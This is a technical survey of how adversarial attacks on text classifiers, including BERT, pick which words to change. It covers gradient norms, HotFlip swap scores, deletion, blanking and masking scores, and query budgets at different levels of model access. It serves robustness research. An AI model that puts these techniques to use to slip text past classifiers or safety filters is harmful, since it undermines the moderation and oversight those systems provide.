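# Finding the words that decide a text classifier's output: gradient saliency and occlusion in adversarial attacks, with and without access to the model

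## How word-targeting attacks work and what the attacker can see

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and a topic classifier sorts news items into subjects such as sport or business. An entailment classifier takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on labelled examples. For each text, the network assigns each class a probability, called a confidence score, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

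The network first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words (subwords) or single characters. It then represents each token as an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers, and does all later computation on those vectors.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

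Replacing one word can be enough to change a text classifier's label. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, show a film review that a recurrent network labelled positive with a confidence score of 96.72%. When they replaced "funny" with "laughable", the network labelled the review negative with a score of 74.78%. In another of their examples, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" changed the label of a story about South Korean uranium experiments from science and technology to world news, which a reader might well have chosen for the original story.

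Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the definition formally. Let $F$ be the victim model, the classifier under attack, and $X$ the original text. Then $X_{\text{adv}}$ is a valid adversarial example if

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \ge \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest value the attacker accepts. The human reader has dropped out of the formula, and an automatic similarity score stands in. "Laughable" shows the risk in that: a thesaurus lists it beside "funny", but plenty of people would take it as an insult to the film.

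The condition $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$ describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. With only two classes, the two goals are the same.

### Why words cannot be nudged

Methods that follow a model's gradient apply directly to images, because pixel values are numbers and an attacker can brighten a pixel by a fraction of a percent and still have an image. Text is discrete, so a small step from "funny" toward "sad" doesn't produce another word, and an attacker can't use these methods on it directly.

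Because embeddings are continuous, an attacker with access to the network's internals can add a small vector to the embedding of "funny", but the resulting point will almost never be the embedding of any word. Ren and colleagues say that image methods don't carry over to text because such a point is hard to map back to a word. Rounding to the nearest word doesn't help much. After a small enough step the nearest word is still "funny", and after a larger one it is another word, which may not have a similar meaning. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that ordinary embeddings place antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together because they occur in similar contexts. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push merely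 related words apart.

The attacker picks from a finite list of substitutes, and each substitution changes the input in a discrete step. The attacker can measure a substitution's effect on the output by trying it, or estimate the effect beforehand, and attacks differ mostly in how they do this.

### The two steps

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, call the two steps word ranking and word replacement. The attacker scores each word for its influence on the decision and sorts the words by score, which gives the importance ranking. Then the attacker goes down the ranking, substituting one word at a time, until the label changes or the words run out. A version close to TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, looks like this:

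```
input: text x, its predicted label y

score every word of x
ranking = words of x, highest score first
current = x

for each word w in ranking:
    list the allowed substitutes for w
    query the model with each substitute placed in current
    if any substitute changes the label:
        return the label-changing text most similar to x
    if any substitute lowers the confidence score of y:
        current = the text that lowers it most

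return failure
```

A query is one text submitted to the victim model. Each attack has rules for which word substitutions are allowed. TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours of the word in a counter-fitted embedding space, discards those with a different part of speech, and then discards any that lower the altered sentence's similarity to the original below a threshold. It never replaces stop words, a list that includes "the", "when" and "none". An attack's search space is the set of all altered texts that its rules allow.

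The attacker ranks the words once, using the original text `x`. Each substitution builds on the earlier ones, so `current` differs more and more from `x`, but the attacker keeps the same order even if the third change has made the tenth-ranked word matter more than the fourth.

### Why attackers rank at all

Take a text of $W$ words where each word has $T$ possible substitutes. Every word then has $T+1$ options, since the attacker may also leave it alone. The choices multiply, and taking away the one combination that changes nothing leaves $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. For 20 words and 5 substitutes that is $6^{20} - 1$, or about 3.7 quadrillion. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take around 116,000 years. (Similarity rules would strike out many of these texts, though the attacker still has to find the good ones among the rest.)

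Plain greedy search avoids the explosion by trying every substitute for every word, keeping the single best change, and starting again from the new text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of queries on the order of $W^2 \cdot T$, because the search runs for up to $W$ rounds with up to $W \cdot T$ trials in each. Greedy search with a ranking visits each word once, which reduces this to the order of $W \cdot T$. The table gives both counts for a text of 20 words and one of 215 words, the average length of the IMDB film reviews that many of these experiments use.

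| Search, with T = 5 | Order of queries | W = 20 | W = 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything | $(T+1)^W - 1$ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶⁷ |
| Plain greedy | $W^2 \cdot T$ | 2,000 | 231,125 |
| Greedy with a ranking | $W \cdot T$ | 100 | 1,075 |

These are orders of growth, and the exact worst cases differ a little. If plain greedy search may change each word only once, each round tests fewer words than the last, and the 20-word text needs at most 1,050 queries. Scoring the 20 words by deleting each in turn adds 20 queries, so the ranked attack needs about 120. Even on this short text, ranking reduces the number of queries roughly ninefold, and that factor grows in proportion to the text's length.

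These shortcuts lower the attacker's success rate, because none of them is guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists. The ranked search is the least thorough, though Yoo and colleagues found that it kept over 60% of the success rate of much more extensive searches. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust on that text.

### What the attacker can see

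How the attacker scores the words depends on how much of the victim model is open to inspection. Three levels of access recur in the literature:

- In the white-box setting the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, so a ranking can use gradient saliency: a token's importance computed from the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to its embedding.
- In the score-based black-box setting the attacker can only submit texts and read the confidence scores, so a ranking can use occlusion: a token's importance measured as the change in output when the attacker deletes it or puts a neutral token in its place.
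- In the hard-label black-box setting the attacker can only submit texts and read the predicted label, so a ranking can use only whether altered copies of the text keep that label.

The names for these attacks vary. NIST calls hard-label attacks "decision-based", while *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) call score-based attacks "soft-label". NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, which isn't needed to rank words by gradient. NIST has a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

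An attacker with more access to the model can still do everything that one with less access can. A white-box attacker can therefore delete words and watch the scores, and might have reason to. Jin and colleagues call the selection of important words "trivial" in the white-box case, since the attacker can inspect the gradients. That is fair as a remark about computation, because one forward and one backward pass yield a gradient for every token, but it doesn't establish that the gradients pick out the right words.

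Ranking words is much harder when the attacker sees only the predicted label and not the class probabilities. *Explain2Attack* (2020) observes that black-box ranking methods use different formulas but all require the class probability. Without it, deleting any one word from a confidently classified review usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which words matter most. To rank words from labels alone, *LimeAttack* (2023) masks words in many copies of the text, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the model's coefficients as importance scores. The attacker can also compute gradients on a surrogate, a model they own and use in place of the hidden victim, and hope that the gradients carry over.

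### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changes. Many papers instead report accuracy before and after the attack. If the attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, the success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB reviews, which is a success rate of about 85%.

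An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing its search space. Using the same greedy search against the same BERT model on Yelp business reviews, Yoo and colleagues got success rates of 39.5% and 93.2% by changing only the source of the substitutes and the rules for accepting them. Looser rules admit more candidates, so more attacks succeed, though some of those successes are dubious. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 groups of text sources, therefore reports a second success rate that counts a changed prediction only if the original label still holds for the altered text, which excludes many of the changes.

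The number of queries per text is a measure of an attack's efficiency, because each query may cost money and many near-identical texts may alert whoever runs the classifier. Li and Yang estimated that each adversarial example would cost 50 cents to a dollar, based on a thousand queries at the cloud prices of the time. Average query counts are not always comparable across papers, because some average over all attacked texts and others over successful attacks only.

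The share of words changed is the number of substituted words divided by the length of the text. As texts get longer, this share falls even though the number of substituted words rises. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in 20-word film reviews (about three words) and 6.1% in the 215-word IMDB reviews (about thirteen).

Similarity to the original usually means the cosine between two sentence vectors, most often from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. This is the weakest of the four measures. Roth and colleagues judge that automatic similarity scores are not yet close to human judgement. For this reason, Jin and colleagues also had native speakers rate the grammar of a sample of texts, classify the texts, and compare their meaning with the originals.

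An attack can do better on one measure by doing worse on another. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a genetic algorithm that picks its target words at random instead of ranking them. In its best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an attack that ranks words, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm changed nearly twice as many words as BAE.

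### What the model relies on, and what is worth changing

Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "brisk". Deleting "superb" lowers the model's confidence in the positive class by 0.40, and deleting "brisk" lowers it by 0.05, so the model relies more on "superb". But suppose every allowed synonym of "superb" is equally strong praise, and the best swap lowers the score by only 0.02, while replacing "brisk" with "abrupt", a synonym that appears mostly in bad reviews, lowers it by 0.30. The attacker then gains more by changing "brisk", even though ranking the words by deletion puts "superb" first.

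Showing that a word influences a prediction is not enough to show that it is worth perturbing, though the two are easy to confuse. *destroR* (2025), for instance, describes interpretability tools as finding the tokens that most influence a prediction "and are therefore worth perturbing". TextFooler's stop-word rule provides a small counterexample, since "none" can carry a good part of a sentence's meaning but the attack never replaces it.

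Some attacks directly score how useful a change would be. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) defines a word's importance as the largest probability change that any of its substitutes causes. Li and Yang fit a logistic regression to earlier successful and failed queries, and rank words by how strongly their presence is associated with success. They state that their score no longer measures a word's contribution to the prediction.

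Ren and colleagues ranked words by multiplying two quantities. The first is a weight based on the classifier's reliance on the word, measured by how far the score falls when an unknown-word token replaces it. The second is the fall that the word's best substitute achieves. Three of the attacks they ran allow a fairly clean comparison, because they chose substitutes by the same rule and differed only in the order of the words. On IMDB reviews with a convolutional network, attacking words in reading order cut accuracy to 10.00%, ordering by reliance alone cut it to 9.64%, and the combined score cut it to 5.50%. The share of words replaced fell from 15.06% to 14.38% and then to 3.81%. With a recurrent network, ordering by reliance did slightly worse than reading order. Most of the combined score's gain probably came from the substitute's effect, since a difference of 0.1 in reliance changes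 a word's weight by only about a tenth.

To find the best substitute for every word, the attacker must try them all. For 20 words with 5 substitutes each, that takes 100 queries before the first change, compared with 20 for deleting each word once. Most attacks therefore use the deletion score, treating the words the model relies on as a proxy for the words worth changing.

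## Scoring words by the gradient

A white-box attacker gets a gradient vector for each token and has to reduce it to one number before sorting the words. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same words differently.

### One backward pass

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. In the forward pass, the network turns these into a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into confidence scores $p_k$ that add up to 1. The attacker computes the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the predicted label. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls, so the attacker wants to raise it.

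The backward pass applies the chain rule from $L$ back through the layers to the embeddings. For each token $i$ it yields the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i},$$

a vector as long as the embedding. Each entry of $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes when the matching entry of $e_i$ increases slightly and everything else stays put. Training a network involves the same calculation, except that training goes on to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker leaves them alone and reads the derivatives at the input.

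One backward pass covers all the words because the calculation starts from a single number, $L$. At each layer, it uses only the derivatives for that layer's outputs to compute the derivatives for its inputs, for every token at once. The pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, however many tokens there are. Getting the same numbers by nudging each entry of each embedding would take 64,500 forward passes for a 215-word review with 300-number embeddings. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, needed a fast attack to generate training examples in bulk, and they roughly halved TextFooler's running time by replacing its deletion scores with gradients.

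Some attackers differentiate the confidence score instead of the loss. This doesn't change how the norm-based scores below rank tokens, since $\partial L/\partial e_i = -\frac{1}{p_y}\,\partial p_y/\partial e_i$ and the factor $1/p_y$ is the same for every token in the text. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) differentiates the margin between the label's logit and the highest other logit. With two classes this also gives the same ranking, but with more than two it can give a different one, because a word that affects only a third class no longer counts.

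### From a vector to a number

The usual score is the length of the gradient vector, its norm $\lVert g_i \rVert$. To see what it measures, suppose the attacker moves the embedding of token $i$ by a small vector $\delta$. The loss then changes by approximately $g_i \cdot \delta$, and

$$g_i \cdot \delta \;\le\; \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert \delta \rVert_2,$$

with equality only when $\delta$ points the same way as $g_i$. So the norm is the fastest rate at which the loss could rise per unit of distance, if the attacker could move in the best direction. Usually they can't, because the allowed substitutes for a word lie in a handful of directions that may be nowhere near the best one. Roth and colleagues make the same complaint, that magnitude without direction can't predict the effect of a change precisely, though they still consider the norm a sound heuristic.

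Scoring words by the gradient has a precedent in continuous optimization. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) describes a gradient-guided greedy attack inspired by the Gauss-Southwell rule. Under that rule, an optimizer that can adjust only one coordinate at a time picks the one with the largest derivative. In a text attack, each word corresponds to a coordinate. The analogy is loose because an optimizer can move a coordinate by any amount in either direction, which an attack can't do with a word.

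The choice of norm also varies. Liu and colleagues use the Euclidean (L2) norm, while Yoo and Qi use the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values. A gradient of $(0.8, 0)$ scores higher than one of $(0.5, 0.5)$ under the L2 norm (0.8 versus about 0.71) but lower under the L1 norm (0.8 versus 1.0).

The gradient norm can miss how much a word matters, even in a very simple classifier. Suppose the model averages the embeddings of a review's $n$ tokens and takes the dot product of that average with a fixed weight vector $w$ to get its logit. The gradient of the logit with respect to each token's embedding is $w/n$, so "superb" and "the" get the same norm, and the attacker can't use it to rank the words.

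Multiplying the gradient by the embedding fixes this case. The score is the dot product $g_i \cdot e_i$. If the attacker differentiates the logit of the averaging classifier, the score equals $w \cdot e_i / n$, which is exactly what the word contributes to the logit. In a deeper network, the score only approximates the effect of shrinking the embedding to the zero vector, which makes it similar to occlusion. If the attacker differentiates the loss instead, words that support the current label have negative scores, so the attacker flips the sign before sorting.

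The product counts only the part of the gradient that lies along the embedding, so a token whose gradient is perpendicular to its embedding scores zero even if some substitute would change the loss a lot. The score also depends on where the zero vector is, and the zero vector is usually not the embedding of any word. A variant squares the entry-by-entry products before adding them so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel, but the score no longer separates words that support the label from words that oppose it.

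### Scoring a particular swap

If the attacker already has a substitute in mind, there is no need to guess at the direction. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so the estimated change in the loss is

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i.$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this score in *HotFlip*, an attack on classifiers that read single characters. They wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, which have an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 everywhere else. Changing $a$ to $b$ subtracts 1 at $a$'s entry and adds 1 at $b$'s, so the estimate is the derivative at $b$ minus the derivative at $a$. The two versions agree because a network gets its embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table of embeddings, so the derivative at entry $b$ is $e_b \cdot g_i$.

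Expanding the brackets gives $e_b \cdot g_i - e_a \cdot g_i$. The second term is the negated gradient-times-embedding score, and the first depends on the substitute. When $b$ is a close synonym with a nearby embedding, the two terms nearly cancel, so a word can have a large gradient-times-embedding score and still have no substitute that helps the attacker.

In a made-up example with two-number embeddings, a classifier labels "a charming, slow film" positive. The only allowed substitutes are "pleasant" for "charming", with embedding (1.5, 0.5), and "leisurely" for "slow", with embedding (0.1, 1.3).

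| | charming | slow |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient of the loss | (−0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0) |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times embedding, sign flipped | 0.6 | 0 |
| Swap score of the substitute | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The norm ranks "slow" first because moving its embedding along the first coordinate would raise the loss quickly. But "leisurely" differs from "slow" mostly in the second coordinate, where the gradient is zero. The attacker can also use the swap score to avoid a bad substitute. If the rules allowed replacing "charming" with "delightful", whose embedding is (2.4, −0.2), the score would be −0.20. The loss should then fall, and the model should assign a higher probability to the review being positive.

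The attacker can score every possible swap from the same backward pass, because multiplying the gradients by the embedding table gives $e_b \cdot g_i$ for every position $i$ and token $b$. For a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols, this takes one forward and one backward pass, while finding the best single change by trial would take about 14,000 queries. To make a series of changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each one and use beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates.

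HotFlip made a character-level classifier of news topics assign a wrong label, with a confidence score of at least 0.9, to more than 90% of texts while changing at most 10% of the characters. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label a world-news story as science and technology.

Swapping words was much harder. On film-review sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues required a word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they ruled out stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. This is weak evidence about the quality of the swap score, since there were so few swaps to choose from.

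HotFlip doesn't need a separate ranking step. *OutFlip* (2021) restates the method for whole words and points out that choosing the highest-scoring allowed swap determines both which word to replace and what to replace it with. An attacker who still wants a ranking can score each word by its best allowed swap. This identifies the words worth changing without extra queries, but it relies on estimates, whereas a more patient attacker would try every substitute.

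Roth and colleagues point out that those estimates assume the loss is close to linear around the text and all the other features stay fixed. They think that probably neither assumption holds in most cases, but that the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway. They also describe a compromise by Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), who used the gradient to shortlist swaps and then ran the model on each one to see which did best.

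### From subwords to words

BERT and similar models keep common words whole and split rarer ones into subwords, so the backward pass may give several gradient vectors for one word. The attacker swaps whole words and therefore needs one score per word.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), which ranks words to detect attacks, adds up the L2 norms of a word's pieces so that morphologically complex words count in proportion. Liu and colleagues average the L2 norms instead, and Yoo and Qi also average over the pieces.

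Suppose "unwatchable" splits into three pieces with norms of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, while "dull" is a single token with a norm of 0.4. Summing the norms ranks "unwatchable" first, by 0.6 to 0.4, while averaging them ranks "dull" first, by 0.4 to 0.2. Summing favours words with many pieces, which tend to be long or rare. It also favours misspellings. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "boston" stays whole but "bosfon" splits into three pieces. Averaging fills the top of the ranking with single-token words, mostly short and common ones, because a word's weaker pieces offset an influential one and an average over several pieces tends towards the middle.

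Summing over a word's pieces is reasonable for an attack that replaces whole words, because replacing a word changes all of its pieces and, to a first approximation, their effects on the loss add up. The average is closer to measuring how sensitive the model is to a typical piece, which may suit an attacker who plans to alter only part of the word.

The order of averaging and taking the norm matters too. TextAttack, the open-source library that Yoo and colleagues used for their benchmark, averages the gradient vectors and then takes the L1 norm. If a word has two pieces with gradients $(0.3, -0.1)$ and $(-0.3, 0.1)$, the average vector is zero and the word drops to the bottom of the ranking. Averaging the two L1 norms would give 0.4. It's hard to see why the gradients should cancel, since a substitute would usually move the two pieces in different directions.

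### Early attacks

Some of the first attacks to use gradients on text used them for something other than ranking words. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Such a network processes a text one word at a time and feeds its state back into itself, and this loop prevents direct use of the chain rule. Papernot and colleagues unfolded the network into a chain with one copy per word, so that the backward pass works as usual.

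For each word they kept only the signs of the derivatives. From a dictionary of 10,000 words, they chose the replacement whose offset from the original best matched, entry by entry, the signs of a change that would lower the current class's score. The signs keep the gradient's direction and discard its magnitude, roughly the reverse of taking its norm. They used the gradient to choose the replacement, but the algorithm's only instruction for choosing the position is to select a word in the sequence.

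Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06, made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews. The network had trained on these reviews and had classified them with 100% accuracy, compared with 78.21% on new ones. The changes did not have to preserve meaning or grammar. For example, the opening "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used the gradient to find where to edit a text. Their main target was a classifier that took single characters as input and sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as film, company and building. For each text, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every character's one-hot vector and scored each character by the largest absolute value in its gradient. They called the 50 highest-scoring characters "hot".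 A word with at least three hot characters was a hot word, and adjacent hot words were merged into a hot phrase.

Counting hot characters is another way to build a word score from smaller units, and it leans heavily towards long words. Imagine a 300-character text where the 50 hot characters fall at random, so that each character has a one-in-six chance of being hot. A four-letter word would then qualify about 1.6% of the time and a ten-letter word about 22% of the time. (Taken literally, the rule excludes two-letter words altogether, yet "is" appears among the top phrases for buildings. Perhaps spaces counted as characters.)

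Hot phrases in the text under attack showed where to insert, misspell or remove words. The most frequent hot phrases in a class's training texts supplied words to insert, such as "historic" for buildings. Inserting "historic" into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed its label from company, at 99.7% confidence, to building, at 88.6%. Removing just the word "British" from a hot phrase in an entry on a television series cut confidence in the film label from 95.5% to 60.5%.

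Liang and colleagues list the gradient entries of the two letters involved in one misspelling, "film" to "flim", to show that the change goes in the right direction, which it does. Their numbers also allow a rough check of how well the gradient predicts the size of the effect. Combining the entries as in HotFlip's score gives an estimated rise of about 0.07 in the loss for the film class. The classifier went from 99.6% confidence in film to 99.0% in company, so if the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence score, it rose by at least 4.6, more than sixty times the estimate. The loss is almost flat at 99.6% confidence, so the slope there gives little idea of how steeply it rises further on.

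Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, used the gradient for ranking alone. In the white-box version of their attack, a word's score is an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class's confidence score with respect to every word:

$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $F_y$ is the confidence score of the predicted class. The formula treats the word $x_i$ as a single number, although the experiments represent words by 300-number embeddings, and the paper does not explain how the vector of derivatives becomes one score. That detail could matter for the simplest of their three victim models, a logistic regression. If it worked on averaged embeddings, a norm would leave every word tied.

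The attack then goes down the ranking much as TextFooler does, but its candidates for each word are four kinds of small misspelling and one near neighbour in embedding space. It gives up if the similarity to the original falls to 0.8. Li and colleagues compared it with altering a random 10% of the words, and with a method that shifts the embeddings along the sign of the gradient and rounds each one to the nearest word. These are the success rates on IMDB reviews:

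| Victim model | TextBugger | Shift and round | Random 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 90.5% | 36.2% | 1.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 86.7% | 31.5% | 0.8% |

TextBugger changed 4.2% to 6.9% of the words, fewer than the random baseline, and did far better. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack has to choose important words to succeed.

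The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two attacks differ in more than the choice of words. TextBugger tries five edits on each word, keeps the most damaging, and continues until the label changes. The baseline alters a fixed share of the words, and the paper doesn't say how. If it applied a random edit to each word, much of the gap could come from TextBugger's selection of edits. When Yoo and colleagues chose substitutes the same way for gradient order and random order, they found a far smaller gap.

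## Scoring words by removing them

An attacker who can read confidence scores but can't compute gradients can find out how much a word matters by taking it out and querying the classifier again. Let $x$ be the text, $x_{\setminus i}$ the text without its $i$-th word, and $F_y$ the confidence score of the predicted label $y$. The word's removal score is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Scoring $n$ words takes $n+1$ queries, one for the original text and one for each word. No query depends on the result of another, so the attacker can send them all at once. The number of queries doesn't depend on how hard the classifier is to fool. On IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler needed an average of 524 queries against a convolutional network and 1,134 against BERT. Scoring the words accounts for roughly 215 of these queries, or about two-fifths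 of the total for the convolutional network and a fifth for BERT.

Removal is still a common way to rank words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) treats it as the standard method for word-level attacks and tests an alternative that fits a linear model to many masked copies of the text. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) also assumes that the attacker can read probabilities, and looks for more efficient ways to find the influential words.

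Liang and colleagues give a worked example, using the encyclopedia entry on a television series that they also attacked with gradients. The entry has 70 words, and the classifier labelled it as a film with a confidence score of 95.5%. They blanked out one word at a time, which took 70 further queries. These are four of the results:

| Word blanked out | Confidence in "film" | Removal score, in points |
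|---|---|---|
| television | 53.3% | 42.2 |
| British | 68.6% | 26.9 |
| & (second word) | 97.8% | −2.3 |
| Edward (first word) | 98.2% | −2.7 |

A negative score means that the classifier is more confident without the word. The attacker should keep "Edward", because it already lowers the classifier's confidence in "film". The norm of a gradient is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it.

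### Where the method came from

Researchers used occlusion on images before anyone applied it to text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position, to find out whether an image classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

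Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did something similar with language models, erasing single entries of embeddings, hidden units and whole words. They measured the effect on the loss for the correct label, $S = -\log p$. The importance scores in their tables correspond to the relative increase

$$\frac{S(x_{\setminus i}) - S(x)}{S(x)},$$

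averaged over the texts that contain the word. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which can't be right for tables where "masterpiece" has a large positive score.)

Within a single text, this score ranks words in the same order as the plain difference in confidence, since $S(x)$ is the same for every word and the loss rises whenever the confidence falls. Across texts, the two can rank words very differently. A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 has a relative score of about 9.5, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 scores only 0.74. "Masterpiece" had an average score of 104 with a recurrent network that reads in both directions, perhaps because the network was nearly certain about some of the sentences containing it.

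Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wanted to explain decisions and find errors, so they were also interested in negative scores. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which the dataset labels strongly positive, erasing "bonehead" cut the loss by 82%, apparently because the network had treated the word as negative.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose joint removal changes the label. This can reveal words that provide overlapping evidence. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may barely change the confidence score, while deleting both would change it a lot. Testing every subset is impractical because $n$ words have $2^n$ subsets, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the words to delete. They noted that the result is similar to an adversarial example, except that an adversarial example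 is supposed to look like a real text. The attacks described below mostly score words one at a time.

### What goes in the gap

TextBugger and TextFooler delete the word and close the gap. The word's neighbours become adjacent and every later word moves up one place, so the removal score includes the effects of these changes as well as the loss of the word. In a convolutional network with three-word windows, deleting a word from the middle of a text removes the three windows that contained it and creates two new ones across the join. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so deleting the first word changes the input at every later position.

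Deleting a word disrupts a classifier that reads characters more than one that reads words, because removing a ten-letter word shifts all the text after it by at least ten places. Liang and colleagues instead replaced each word with the same number of spaces, because they wanted one procedure that would work without knowing whether the classifier read characters or words. They took the idea from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it malformed inputs. Word-level classifiers usually discard extra spaces, so for them replacing a word with spaces amounts to deleting it.

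In the television example, "British" looked almost a third more important when it was deleted than when it was replaced with a blank. Deleting it lowered confidence in the film label by 35.0 points, and blanking it out lowered confidence by 26.9. "British" is the eighth word of 70, so deleting it shifts almost the whole entry, and the extra eight points probably come from that shift. This is only one word in one text.

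Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, replace the removed word with an unknown-word token, the entry that a word-level model uses for every word outside its fixed dictionary. This keeps the length of the text and the position of every other word. But the token isn't necessarily neutral, because its embedding depends on the rare words in the training data. If those words came mostly from bad reviews, the token may itself lower the score for "positive".

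The unknown-word token suits their attack, DeepWordBug, particularly well. After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells the top ones by swapping two letters or by adding, deleting or changing one. A word-level model treats nearly every misspelling as an unknown word, so the token used for scoring is the same one that the attack will later produce. Their Replace-1 score,

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n),$$

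where $x_i'$ is the unknown-word token, is therefore the exact effect of misspelling the word in the original text. An accidental match with another dictionary word would break this, but that is unlikely: Gao and colleagues count about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings against a dictionary of at most 50,000 words.

The trick depends on the model having a dictionary of whole words. BERT would split a misspelled or nonsense word typed in place of the removed word into several subword tokens, each with its own embedding.

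The mask token is a more natural choice for BERT. In pre-training, BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and a mask token marks each hidden word's place. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the same token to score words. Unlike deletion, masking indicates that there was a word in the gap. However, the classifier may partly reconstruct the missing word from its context, which would make a predictable word look less important than it is. One mask token also replaces the whole word, so later tokens still move if the word consisted of several subwords.

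BERT-Attack also differs in the output it compares. Its formula takes the fall in the label's logit, the raw score before the softmax:

$$I_i = o_y(x) - o_y(x_{i \to \text{mask}}).$$

If masking a word lowers every class's logit by 1, this score is 1 even though the confidence scores don't change. An attacker can recover logits from confidence scores only up to an additive constant, which may differ between queries. As written, BERT-Attack therefore requires more access than the usual score-based setting provides.

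### When removal changes the label

TextFooler adds a term for words whose deletion changes the predicted label. If the label stays at $y$, the score is the plain difference. If it changes to some other label $\bar y$, the score is

$$I_i = \big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[F_{\bar y}(x_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar y}(x)\big],$$

which adds the new label's gain to the old label's loss.

With two classes, the extra term doesn't change the ranking. One class gains exactly what the other loses, so the term doubles the score. The words whose deletion changes the label were already at the top, because deleting one of them leaves $F_y$ below 0.5, while deleting any other word leaves it above 0.5.

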